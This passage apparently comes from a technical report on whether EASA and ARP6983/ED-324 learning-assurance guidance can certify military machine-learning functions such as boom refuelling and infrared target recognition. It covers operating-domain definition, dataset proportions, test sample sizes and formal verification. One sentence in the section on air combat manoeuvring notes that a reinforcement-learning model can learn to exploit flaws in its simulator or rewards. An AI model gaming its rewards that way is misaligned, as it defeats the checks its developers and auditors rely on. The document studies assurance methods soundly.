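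Luettig and colleagues exclude every objective on human factors, explainability and ethics, on the grounds that ADIMA does not interact with the crew. Those groups make up nearly half of EASA's list. The exclusion looks too broad for explainability. One objective in that group requires a monitor that checks whether inputs fall within the conditions the model can handle. This monitoring does not involve the crew, and ADIMA's second network does much the same job.

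The developer of an uncrewed combat aircraft could use the same reasoning to set aside the same groups. A system with more authority would then, perversely, have fewer objectives to meet. Luettig and colleagues found the guidance a good fit for systems that advise a pilot but could not fully apply it to their own case. They expected the third issue to add objectives for autonomous systems.

### Two military functions

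In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart (2025) applied the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 to two military functions. They work for Airbus Defence and Space and devised both examples for illustration.

In the first, a tanker refuels another aircraft in flight through a boom. Airbus has already certified a system that steers the boom automatically. The proposed addition is a neural network that draws a box around the receiver aircraft, an F-15 or F-16, in images from the tanker's cameras. The civil safety assessment resulted in DAL D and a requirement that the network's errors have no worse than a minor effect on safety.

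The requirement probably explains why a function that helps guide a boom towards another aircraft is only at DAL D. The rest of the boom system would have to keep a misplaced box from causing a collision. The civil method works well here because the harm to be avoided is an accident in flight, and engineers can trace how a misplaced box would lead to a wrong movement of the boom.

The second example is automatic target recognition on a surveillance drone. A neural network examines infrared images and labels objects such as tanks, airfields and missile launchers. A human operator receives the labels and decides what to do. The assessment resulted in DAL E, the lowest assurance level, because no error by the network endangers the drone or other aircraft. EASA's table of objectives has no column for DAL E. The network would probably also count as Level 1A, the lowest AI level, since it only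 analyses information for the operator.

This grading is correct under the civil rules. Suppose the network labels a bus as a missile launcher, the operator believes it, and another aircraft destroys the bus. The drone has flown safely and the weapon has worked as intended. The civil assessment covers failures that could harm the aircraft, the people on board or others exposed to an accident, so deaths from a deliberate attack on the wrong object fall outside it. The opposite error also falls outside it, as does a failed missile warning. If the network labels a real launcher as a truck, a friendly crew may fly within range and die.

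A conventional program for recognising targets would also get DAL E, so this gap exists even without machine learning. EASA's general principle that AI should bring no more risk to people than an equivalent traditional system therefore does not close it. Machine learning makes the gap more serious, because nobody can read a neural network's rule for recognising a launcher, and at DAL E the developer does not have to produce the evidence about data and testing that would substitute for reading it.

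A model that only advises an operator may need little assurance if the operator can catch its errors, which depends on what else the operator can see. Someone with clear video from a second sensor can reject a bad label, but someone with only a grainy infrared image and a confidence score may have no real basis for disagreeing.

EASA makes a similar distinction in its 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, in a passage on AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification to a suitable level if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check. This test would give a more sensible result for target recognition than the DAL does. The civil texts do not classify choosing a target as a safety-related activity, so an air force would first have to decide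 that it is one.

De Cacqueray and colleagues reply that developers should follow the learning assurance process for target recognition anyway, because it makes the system more effective and more often available, both of which matter to the mission. This is good engineering advice, but it has two weaknesses as a substitute for a requirement. It appeals to mission success rather than the safety of people whom a wrong label might kill, so it gives a commander no reason to accept delay for their sake. It also leaves open how thorough the developer must be, which the DAL would normally determine.

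A military authority could solve this by grading mission consequences separately, including deaths on the ground, and applying the stricter grade. The Airbus paper similarly suggests that future military standards may have to emphasise mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics. The civil texts would then supply the activities for each grade, but the air force would have to define the grades.

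### What the joint standard leaves out

Both Airbus models fall within the scope of the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 because they learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in flight, but many other combat functions fall outside it. In their slides on Draft 7, SAE International and EUROCAE describe the standard's limits as deliberately cautious. The committee capped the standard at DAL C because the technology is new and its uncertainties could affect functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

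Learning in flight is also excluded because it would soon make the installed model different from the one engineers tested, and the committee's reasoning depends on the two being the same. The committee treats an installed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it judges safety by performance against set thresholds. This suggests that a model that is wrong one time in fifty is correct if the requirement allows that error rate, and the rest of the system must cope with the errors.

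EASA's draft rules also bar "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems" (quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*) so that innovation can develop within manageable limits.

Information security and human factors seem to be missing from the draft mainly because work on them started late. The committee approved its security subgroup only in July 2025, weeks before opening the draft to public comment, and the subgroup's first task was to find out what was missing. The human factors subgroup was still choosing use cases.

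These omissions are more serious for an air force than for an airline, because enemies will try to deceive a model and the operator may be the only person in a position to notice. EASA's concept paper covers only those security risks that affect safety. A decoy that fools a target recognition model does not endanger the drone carrying the model, so a developer following the civil wording could ignore such decoys. The Airbus paper adds its own requirement for resistance to decoys.

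Air combat manoeuvring is the clearest case of a function outside the scope. Developers can train software for it by reinforcement learning in simulated fights. Nobody labels the correct manoeuvre for each moment, and often it isn't known, so objectives about label accuracy do not apply. An auditor would have to examine the simulator and the rewards, because a model can learn to exploit a mistake in either. Even if the committee solved this problem, the function would still be too critical for the scope on a crewed fighter, where a bad manoeuvre near the ground could kill the pilot. It would also be Level 3 if the pilot could not intervene in every action.

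Other functions each fall outside the guidance for one reason. A jammer that adapts to an unfamiliar radar during a mission falls outside because it learns in flight. A model that sorts unknown radar signals into groups without labels uses unsupervised learning, which the joint standard excludes and EASA would accept only at DAL D. A terrain-following system could learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, but an error at low altitude could destroy the aircraft, so the system would need a higher assurance level than DAL C. Capdevila Llompart lists evasive manoeuvres and weapon integration among the matters that may require a different approach to military certification.

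The exclusion of learning in flight may be the hardest for air forces to accept. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest such learning as one way to keep up with an enemy's new decoys and jamming, but note that the draft standard does not address it. Reinforcement learning is closer to having civil guidance, but until EUROCAE publishes its planned gap analysis, an air force that wants such guidance for a manoeuvring model will have to work from EASA's proposed third issue.

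## Defining the operating conditions and the data that must cover them

Once a developer knows which objectives apply, they describe how, where and when people will use the system. For a learned component, this description also determines which examples the developer collects. A condition missing from the description will probably be missing from both the training data and the test data, so the tests won't reveal the gap.

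### From operations to an ODD

EASA expects the developer to begin with a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view. It covers who the users are, what they want to achieve, how they share tasks with the system, and scenarios of use, including some in which the system performs badly. From this the developer derives the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as weather, geography and altitude. Aircraft engineers already record such conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for machine learning.

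The ODD applies only to the learned component and is more detailed than the operational domain. A camera system might have to work in daylight, but its neural network receives only pixels, so the ODD also needs limits on brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The developer traces each condition back to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one, and experts review the list for errors and omissions.

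The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, for example if the network performs well only in better weather than the aircraft may meet. It can also be wider. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that a wider range gives the model more varied examples near the limits of its intended use. They also note that the car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA calls the operational domain. An air force that borrows from both industries could easily confuse the two levels.

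### An ODD for collision avoidance

EASA specifies what these descriptions must contain but gives little help with producing them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center propose a step-by-step method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They tried it on PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. PYCASX is modelled on the ACAS X systems, which look up their advice in precomputed tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. It uses neural networks to compress the tables, with one component for vertical advice and another for turns.

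In the concept of operations, the aircraft flies in controlled European airspace. It and any aircraft it might hit get their positions from GPS and broadcast them by radio. The pilot checks that the advice is safe and then follows it. Werner and colleagues worked through this concept layer by layer to produce an operational domain of 37 conditions, each with a range or value and marked as included or excluded. For example, the domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather.

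The team then considered whether each condition mattered to the vertical component. Some conditions are physical ranges. Others, such as the flight rules in force, matter because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore which encounters appear in the data. The team converted the physical ranges into quantities the component works with and added the properties of the sensors. It also looked for missing factors by drawing a diagram of an encounter and checking an existing dataset. The resulting ODD has 16 conditions.

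| Condition for the whole system | What happens to it in the vertical ODD |
|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft, 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Becomes the height difference, up to 10,000 feet either way |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft, up to 5,000 feet per minute up or down | Stays the same |
| Latitude and longitude, anywhere | Dropped as irrelevant |
| Terrain and structures, excluded | Dropped, because other equipment warns of them |
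| Ability to turn at 3 degrees per second or more | Dropped here but kept in the ODD for turns |
| Position from GPS | Gains a position error, set to zero |
| A pilot on board or on the ground | Gains a reaction time, set to zero |

The limit on height difference follows from the other ranges. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time. The training data must therefore cover all height differences up to 10,000 feet, but the developer doesn't need a separate set for each altitude.

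The two values set to zero are less convincing. Werner and colleagues neglect GPS error because only uncommon events, such as solar storms, cause large errors, and they follow earlier research in assuming that the pilot reacts instantly. These simplifications are reasonable for a research prototype. In a war, though, an enemy may jam satellite navigation every day, and a hostile aircraft will not broadcast its position. An air force could add both conditions to the table, but it would not learn to do so from the civil standards that the team used to refine its ranges. Under this method, developers assume that any condition absent from the table has no effect and must then validate that assumption, which may be the hardest part of the work for a combat aircraft.

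The team's ODD for turns lists 18 conditions, while an earlier ODD for a similar system, from a research project for EASA, lists six. Werner and colleagues argue that the extra detail prevents mistakes. For instance, the shorter version does not restrict the other aircraft to aeroplanes, so helicopters could enter the dataset unnoticed. This is a fair point, but extra conditions don't help if their values are unrealistic.

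The team acknowledges that the table format also cannot express a range that depends on another condition or changes over time. EASA wants developers to record such dependencies, and combat aircraft have many. For example, a drone might meet jamming only near its target, where it also flies lowest.

### What the data must satisfy

The developer bases the data quality requirements on the ODD. EASA wants these to include image resolution, protection against corruption and a record of where each item came from. Completeness, representativeness, accuracy and independence are the hardest requirements to satisfy.

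A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD. One check EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into intervals and count the examples in every combination. This works for a few conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three conditions with ten intervals each give 1,000 combinations, and ten such conditions give ten billion. Images are also difficult to cover because no list of conditions can include every possible background.

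To be representative, the examples should follow the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in service. Standard statistical tests can compare the two for simple quantities such as altitude, but the developer must know the real distribution and often doesn't. Werner and colleagues left the distributions in their ODD blank, except for constants, because they had not yet collected the data. They are also unsure whether EASA would let a developer derive an ODD from existing data, or only from the system's requirements.

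The research project behind the six-condition ODD looked for better ways to measure the completeness and representativeness of data. *MLEAP*, the summary of its 2024 final report by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, describes tests of several methods on images, speech and tables of numbers. No single method was enough to measure either property. The results were imprecise and needed careful expert analysis, and those for speech were not helpful. An air force that adopts the civil requirements therefore also needs experts who know its operations well enough to judge whether a dataset resembles them.

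Accuracy covers errors from sensors, reliance on a single source, data cleaning and labelling. EASA asks for special care in checking labels because they serve as the correct answers in training and testing.

Independence means keeping separate the data used to train the model, to adjust it during development and to test it at the end. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no data point with the other two, though EASA may accept some overlap if the function is not very critical. Ideally, the test set consists of real data, with synthetic data added for conditions such as the edge of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for a model that imitates another model, which can be tested entirely on data from the original. The collision avoidance networks probably qualify because they are meant to reproduce a table, but a network that recognises aircraft in camera images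 does not.

### The refuelling example

De Cacqueray and colleagues give examples of requirements for the refuelling network, which is DAL D. At system level, it must find F-15s and F-16s in clear and cloudy skies, over sea and desert, when the receiver aircraft's roll is within set limits. The refined requirements replace clear and cloudy skies with four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. The network must also cope with different types of cloud and with a boom that hides part or all of the receiver.

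The refined conditions don't include night. The original requirement didn't mention time of day, so the developer can trace every new condition to an old one without noticing the gap. A customer who expected to refuel after dark would have to catch the omission.

The data requirements then specify that 30% of images in the main datasets show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both types and 10% no receiver. Each lighting condition accounts for 25%. The published examples set no proportions for sea and desert. There are 32 combinations of aircraft, lighting and surface. If the surfaces are split evenly and the proportions are independent, each combination with no receiver makes up 10% × 25% × 50%, or 1.25%, of the set. In a set of 32,000 images, each of these combinations would have 400 images, and each of the others would have 1,200.

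The requirements do not guarantee these numbers, because they fix each proportion separately. Suppose that every image showing only F-15s comes from flights over the sea, every image showing only F-16s from flights over desert, and the rest divide evenly. The set still has the right shares of aircraft and surfaces, but the network could learn to tell the two types apart by the colour of the background, and it would score well on a test set with the same flaw. To prevent this, the developer has to set minimum numbers for combinations of conditions as well as for single conditions.

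Also, 400 images are not necessarily 400 independent pieces of evidence. Some of the data comes from flight test videos, and a camera running at 25 frames per second records 400 images in 16 seconds. De Cacqueray and colleagues require each image to belong to only one dataset, but a developer could meet this requirement and still put one frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. Assigning each whole flight to one set or the other would be safer.

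Equal shares also make the test score harder to interpret. Suppose the network misses the receiver in 9% of images from cloudy mornings and 1% of the others. If cloudy mornings make up a quarter of the balanced test set, the average miss rate is 3%. If the air force does 70% of its refuelling on cloudy mornings, the rate in service will be 6.6%. Balanced data is still useful because it gives the developer enough examples of uncommon conditions. The developer can correct the average afterwards, but only if it knows how often the customer flies in each condition.

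Labelling the images' lighting by average brightness may reduce accuracy. An image of pale desert under cloud could be as bright as one of dark sea in sunshine, and brightness alone can hardly distinguish a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon. The recording time and a weather report would probably give better labels for real images, and the simulator already has this information for synthetic ones.

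### The target recognition example

A military function can need much more data, as shown by the requirements that de Cacqueray and colleagues wrote for the DAL E target recognition network. The network searches infrared images for three types of target: vehicles (trucks, ships and tanks), infrastructure (bases, communication towers and airfields) and weapon systems (missile launchers and artillery).

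There are eight content classes. Seven consist of the possible combinations of the three target types, with 12% of images each, and the eighth is images without a target, with 16%. Day, night and the transition between them get a third each. Five environments (snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban) get 20% each, and 10% of images contain decoys. Together these give 240 combinations. If the proportions are again independent, a set of 10,000 images would have the following numbers for each environment and time of day:

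| Content of the image | Share of the set | Images in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No target, no decoy | 0.96% | 96 |
| One of the 12% classes, no decoy | 0.72% | 72 |
| No target, but a decoy | 0.11% | About 11 |
| One of the 12% classes, with a decoy | 0.08% | 8 |

A developer would need 500,000 images to match the refuelling example's 400 per combination in the last row. Eight images are too few to measure performance well, since a model that is wrong 30% of the time would still get all eight right about once in 17 attempts. The third row matters just as much, because the network is most likely to send a weapon to the wrong place when there is a decoy with no real target nearby.

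The real coverage may be even thinner. If the class is vehicles alone, its eight images must cover trucks, ships and tanks, which leaves fewer than three of each on average. But some combinations hardly exist, such as a ship in a forest, and the developer can remove them and allocate their images to other combinations. EASA asks developers to identify such infeasible cases when they define the ODD.

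A separate dataset for testing robustness has decoys in 40% of its images. If the other proportions stayed the same, each combination in the last row would appear in 32 of every 10,000 images. However, the examples set no proportions for targets, environments or times of day in this dataset, so all its decoys could appear in daylight in a forest.

There is a larger gap between the system requirements and the data requirements. At system level, the network must work in desert, but desert is not among the five environments in the data requirements. Those five make up 100% of the images, so a set that met the requirement exactly would contain no desert. The system must also work in all four seasons, but the refined examples mention only snow. If each season needed an equal share, the eight images would become two per season.

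De Cacqueray and colleagues' process for these illustrative requirements includes a review to check that the refined requirements comply with the originals, which should catch the missing desert condition. The example still shows how easily a condition can be lost between two tables, even in a short list written by experienced engineers. Counting images would not have revealed the mistake, because the images are counted against the refined list.

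### Secrecy, scarce data and a changing enemy

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that developers could apply the civil process to both examples, but that military secrecy may leave them with the wrong inputs to that process. A customer may not be able to tell the manufacturer where it plans to operate or against whom. The manufacturer then writes an incomplete ODD, and collects data and tests the model to match it. If the manufacturer knows only about planned flights over sea and desert, the refuelling network can pass every test and still fail over Arctic snow.

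An air force may keep the ODD secret because it describes the conditions in which a target recognition model should work, and so indicates where an enemy could hide from the model. But secrecy reduces the number of experts who can review the document for omissions.

Real data is scarce even for refuelling, where both aircraft belong to friendly forces. De Cacqueray and colleagues say existing images do not cover the ODD. A civil company that needs more pictures of a runway in rain can send an aircraft on a wet day, but an air force can't arrange to photograph an enemy missile launcher in snow at dusk. It has to rely on intelligence images, captured equipment or similar equipment from other countries, none of which is likely to cover every combination of conditions.

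Labels are also less reliable. The developer knows which aircraft was behind the tanker in a refuelling test, but nobody may know whether an object in a reconnaissance image was a launcher or a decoy, since a good decoy also deceives the person labelling the image. The requirement to record decoys is therefore easy to meet only for those that the developer's own side placed. If a labeller marks an enemy decoy as a real launcher, the network will learn to make the same mistake, and a test with similar labels will count it as correct.

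The enemy can also change the conditions once the model is in service. De Cacqueray and colleagues mention decoys and infrared jammers, and warn that an ODD may go out of date quickly. EASA requires confidence that data applies to the period of intended use. An airline can often meet this requirement with data several years old, because runways and clouds change little, but data on an enemy's camouflage may be out of date within weeks.

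Representativeness is even harder to define against an enemy. The civil method treats the frequency of a condition as a fact about the world that the developer can estimate. The 10% figure for decoys has no such basis, because the enemy chooses how often to use them. If an enemy discovers that the network performs badly against decoys in snow at night, it will use more of them in those conditions, and a combination that made up 0.08% of the dataset could become common in service. An air force should therefore require a minimum performance in each important combination, because a network with a good average can still perform badly in one that the enemy could exploit.

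### Involving the customer

De Cacqueray and colleagues propose that the customer take part in training the model. EASA's civil guidance already asks applicants to involve user representatives from planning through to approval. In a civil project, those representatives can usually explain their jobs freely. A military customer might instead have to do some of the development work itself, on its own premises and with data that the manufacturer never receives.

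The air force could keep a secret test set drawn from its real plans and tell the manufacturer only the results. If the model scored well on the manufacturer's images and badly on the secret ones, the ODD would probably be missing something. The manufacturer cannot carry out this check alone. But the air force would need its own staff to collect and label the images, and it would have to limit the number of attempts so that the manufacturer did not gradually adjust the model to the secret set.

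Involving the customer can add only what the customer knows. It would solve the Arctic problem, because the air force knows its own plans, but it would not reveal a decoy that the enemy has yet to use.

### Showing that synthetic data is faithful

Synthetic data is the other main remedy, and both examples depend on it. For refuelling, de Cacqueray and colleagues describe a simulator with models of the tanker, the boom and both types of receiver. It can cheaply supply data for rare combinations of conditions and for situations too dangerous to stage in flight. They also use it to test the trained network in scenarios that match the ODD. If the simulator renders sunlight on metal incorrectly, the network may learn from the error in training and then pass a test that contains the same error.

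The refuelling simulator must have realistic shapes and textures, but the requirement includes no measure of realism. A developer could measure it by comparing synthetic and real images of the same scene, or by training a network on synthetic images alone and testing it on real ones. An air force that owns F-15s and F-16s can do both whenever it likes, so synthetic data is a fairly strong remedy in the refuelling case.

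For enemy equipment, the same comparisons need real images, and the simulator was needed because those images were missing. EASA describes a more general check, in which a program estimates whether a dataset comes from the expected distribution. It needs no labels, but it does need data known to come from that distribution. Infrared images are especially hard to simulate because they depend on temperature. A simulator has to predict how warm a launcher's engine gets, how quickly its armour cools after sunset and how its paint radiates heat, which a photograph of the launcher doesn't show.

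A developer can test the simulator on its own side's trucks and launchers and assume that it handles the enemy's equally well. The tests give some evidence that the simulator models weather, terrain and the sensor correctly, since these are the same for both sides. They give much less evidence that it models the enemy's vehicles correctly, and none that it correctly models a decoy whose construction is unknown.

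Mixing real and synthetic images creates another risk. If most images of launchers are real and most images of decoys are synthetic, the network may learn to recognise the simulator's style and so appear to detect decoys well. EASA requires a record of every item's origin, which the developer can use to look for this problem by checking that each class contains both kinds of image.

When real images of enemy equipment are very scarce, they are probably best used for testing, with the model trained mostly on synthetic images. This follows EASA's preference for real test data and gives the air force at least a small direct check on the simulator. However, the model then trains on fewer real examples and may perform worse. If the air force has only a dozen real images of a launcher, all from the same summer, it cannot find out how the network performs on that launcher in winter, however it arranges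 its datasets.

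## Training the model and showing that it works on new data

Once the data is ready, the developer trains the model and tries to show that it will work as well in service as it did in development. These steps complete the first V of the W-shaped process. Much of the work is planning and record-keeping, which any air force could require of its suppliers. The developer also needs evidence of generalisation, which is a model's ability to perform on data not used in its training. Air forces would find the civil methods for producing this evidence harder to adopt, because they rely on statistics that assume nobody is trying to make the model fail.

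### From model requirements to a tested network

EASA wants the developer to plan the training before starting it. The plan covers the type of model, the training algorithm and the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It also states the performance the developer expects on each dataset and how much the output may change when sensor noise or a similar disturbance alters the input.

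In the refuelling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues divide the learned component into three parts. The first resizes the camera image. The second is a convolutional neural network, a kind suited to images, which draws the boxes, names each aircraft's type and gives a confidence score. The third converts the box's position back to the scale of the original image. Only the network learns from data, so the developer can specify and test the other two parts as ordinary software.

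The developer also has to choose the size of the network. A network that is too simple misses real patterns, which statisticians call high bias. One that is too complex may have high variance, meaning that it fits the quirks of its training images and a slightly different set would have produced a noticeably different model. EASA asks for estimates of both, which the developer can get by repeatedly training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. EASA allows a simpler, slightly less accurate model if it still meets its requirements, because simpler models are easier to explain and may generalise better.

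| Step | What the developer does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model requirements | Sets the training method, performance targets and limits on instability | A plan, and confirmation that the model will not learn in service |
| Architecture | Chooses the type and size of model | A description of the model, with estimates of bias and variance |
| Training | Adjusts the weights using the training set | Curves showing how the error fell, and evidence that the training is reproducible |
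| Validation | Checks candidate models on the validation set, changes settings and retrains | Validation scores, and the effect of any later changes such as removing weights |
| Verification | Tests the chosen model on the held-out test set | Test scores, an analysis of errors, results for stability and robustness, and a final description of the model |

An air force that combines EASA's guidance with the joint standard will encounter two meanings of "validation". In machine learning, it means checking candidate models on the validation set, as in the table. In the draft of ARP6983/ED-324, as de Cacqueray and colleagues apply it, it means reviewing whether the requirements and architecture are correct and consistent. A supplier could truthfully report that validation was complete after doing only one of these.

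An auditor can use the records to check that the developer followed the plan, and perhaps to repeat the training. How well the developer can show that the model will work on new data depends on the last row of the table, and therefore on the number of test samples.

### How many samples a test needs

If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that it gets through n independent test samples without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in n samples can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. To show with this confidence that it is below 10⁻⁵, the developer needs about 300,000 samples with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion samples, even with no failures.

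These are probabilities per sample, but the FAA's tolerable frequencies are per flight hour. If a model makes 100 independent decisions an hour and any wrong one causes the failure, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes 10⁻⁷ per decision, and showing that the model meets it takes 30 million samples.

Most image networks make some errors, so the developer has to measure an error rate instead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of samples needed for the measured rate to be within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ:

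n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is about 38,000. With that many samples, a measured error rate of 2% means that the true rate is almost certainly between 1% and 3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The inequality is useful for error rates of a few per cent but impractical for very rare failures, because a margin of 10⁻⁵ would take 38 billion samples.

Both calculations require independent samples, and successive video frames are not independent. If 300,000 images come from ten refuelling flights, the effective sample size may be closer to ten than to 300,000.

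The score must also suit the formula. De Cacqueray and colleagues require the refuelling network to reach a minimum "mean average precision". To calculate this, a tester compares each predicted box with the correct one and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is a fifth of its width too far to one side scores 0.67, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Mean average precision averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It is a good way to compare detectors, but it depends on how the network ranks all its boxes by confidence, so it is not a simple average over images and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. The developer would need a second measure, such as the share of images in which the box is too far off to guide the boom.

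### Why bounds over all models are too loose

The figure of 38,000 also depends on the developer fixing the model before seeing the test results. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer controls the process carefully. One model may do well by luck, and the developer will tend to choose it. EASA also notes that a developer who changes the data or the training after a poor test may need a new test set.

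Choosing between models requires more examples, and the number is easy to calculate if the developer fixes all the models in advance. With k models, the required number of examples becomes n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²). The same formula can cover every model a network could become if k counts all the possible settings of its weights. A small network with about 21,000 weights, each a 32-bit number, has around 675,000 bits and so 2⁶⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

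| What the guarantee covers | Samples needed for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| One model | 38,000 |
| The best of 100 models | 61,000 |
| Any setting of the network's weights | 2.3 billion |

A guarantee of the last kind has one great attraction. Because it holds for whichever model the training produces, the developer can apply it to the training data and does not need a separate test set. EASA has this in mind when it asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. The concept paper offers a formula based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which measures how varied a set of patterns a type of model can fit:

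gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For neural networks, d is usually at least of the same order as the number of weights. With d = 20,000 and a million training images, the formula limits the gap between training and in-service error to 30 percentage points. Under this guarantee, a model with a 1% error rate in training could still be wrong 31% of the time in service. Lowering this limit to one point would take about 2.5 billion images. Many image networks have millions of weights, so they would usually need even more.

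The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any distribution of data and for the worst model the network could become, including one that has only memorised its training images. Training usually finds a much better model. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes such bounds as very pessimistic compared with the performance developers observe, and notes that developers usually train networks on far fewer examples than the theory requires. It adds that even a tight bound limits only the average error and does not rule out individual failures.

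EASA accepts that the bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. For now, it suggests bounds from a large test set, such as the 38,000 samples above. Under EASA's current limits on assurance levels, this objective matters only at DAL C. An air force that adopted the objective would in practice be asking for a large, untouched test set.

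### What MLEAP tested

EASA started the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find concrete ways of meeting its hardest objectives. An Airbus subsidiary, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years studying data, generalisation and robustness. As described earlier, they found no single adequate measure of data completeness or representativeness.

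The project used three cases. In the first, a model transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions. The target is to get no more than 10% of words wrong across several accents. In the second, a model looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, where a network should reproduce a table of advice in full.

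Belkacem and colleagues report that some generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to give confidence that the test results would hold, but that the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures used in these bounds are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on such a measure to choose between models could pick the worse model. Two attempts to correct an imbalance in the ACAS Xu data did not clearly improve generalisation.

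Belkacem and colleagues also question what a target such as 95% accuracy means if nobody has examined the other 5%. At the speech model's target, a ten-word instruction contains one wrong word on average, and a wrong altitude is more serious than a wrong greeting.

The project compared three kinds of method for assessing robustness. Statistical methods run the model on many altered inputs and suit most of the properties EASA asks about, but no sample can cover all possible images. Formal methods give stronger results over a smaller range of inputs. Field trials and expert judgement are the most practical but give less confidence. Belkacem and colleagues suggest using them for low-criticality applications. They also recommend combining methods. An air force can use this comparison unchanged, but it would have to set its own pass marks.

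### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a range, whereas a test checks one input at a time. ACAS Xu became the standard example because its networks are small and take only a few numbers as inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A typical statement to prove is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

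Most of these networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any given combination of units passing on their numbers, the network is a linear formula, and a program called a solver can check whether that formula ever breaks the rule. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A good solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2017 researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

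Faster methods track only the range of values that each unit can take, so they can fail to prove true statements. Suppose two units always carry the same number, between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but calculating it from the two ranges alone gives a range from −1 to 1. If the rule forbids 0.5, the method cannot prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

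Progress since then has been modest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still cites a 2023 comparison in which no tool could both handle large networks and settle every question put to it. Researchers have proved selected properties of collision avoidance networks, but those proofs do not show that a network always gives the same advice as the original table.

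Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the networks' advice with every entry in the table. They used simplified public versions of the system, with 40 small networks for turns and nine for climbs and descents. Each turning network has 53,792 possible inputs, and each vertical one has about four million. The networks matched the table for 99.65% of inputs in the turning system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The team put the remaining inputs, roughly 7,500 and 800,000 respectively, into a lookup table that the system checks before it uses a network. They call this combination a "Safety Net", and it always agrees with the original table on the inputs listed there.

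The team trained the networks on all the inputs and had no separate test set. This departs from normal practice but is reasonable here, because a test set estimates performance on unchecked inputs and the team had checked every input. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method also fits EASA's proposed third issue, which splits the objective on generalisation bounds into one part for before training and another for after it. Exhaustive checking meets the after-training part, but the before-training part remains as hard to meet as before for large networks.

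The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and the system rounds every other input to the nearest one. The turning system has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, and rounding could misplace that aircraft by about 4,400 feet at the maximum range of 56,000 feet. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided this by formally verifying 304,000 small regions instead of single points, but only for one time value and fixed speeds.

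The networks also probably don't save any memory at this scale. The combined systems take up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes (MiB), while a plain list with one byte of advice for each input would do the same job in about 2 and 35 MiB. The team presents its work as a demonstration of method, and the comparison may come out differently for the full ACAS X tables, which are far larger.

The method also needs a table of correct answers, which a target recognition network does not have. Nobody can write a formula for what a missile launcher looks like, and there are far too many possible infrared images to check. For such networks, a developer can usually prove only that the answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular image change slightly. EASA describes formal methods as promising for robustness but so far limited to local checks like this.

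### Objectives that developers cannot fully verify

In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (2024), De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues tried EASA's objectives on a network that imitates a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should be an easy case, because the correct answer is available for any input, the network takes few inputs, and the field varies smoothly. Even so, they found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive amounts of computation and very limited theoretical guarantees. Christensen and colleagues (2025) summarise the criticism more bluntly, saying that developers can check some objectives only empirically, and others not at all.

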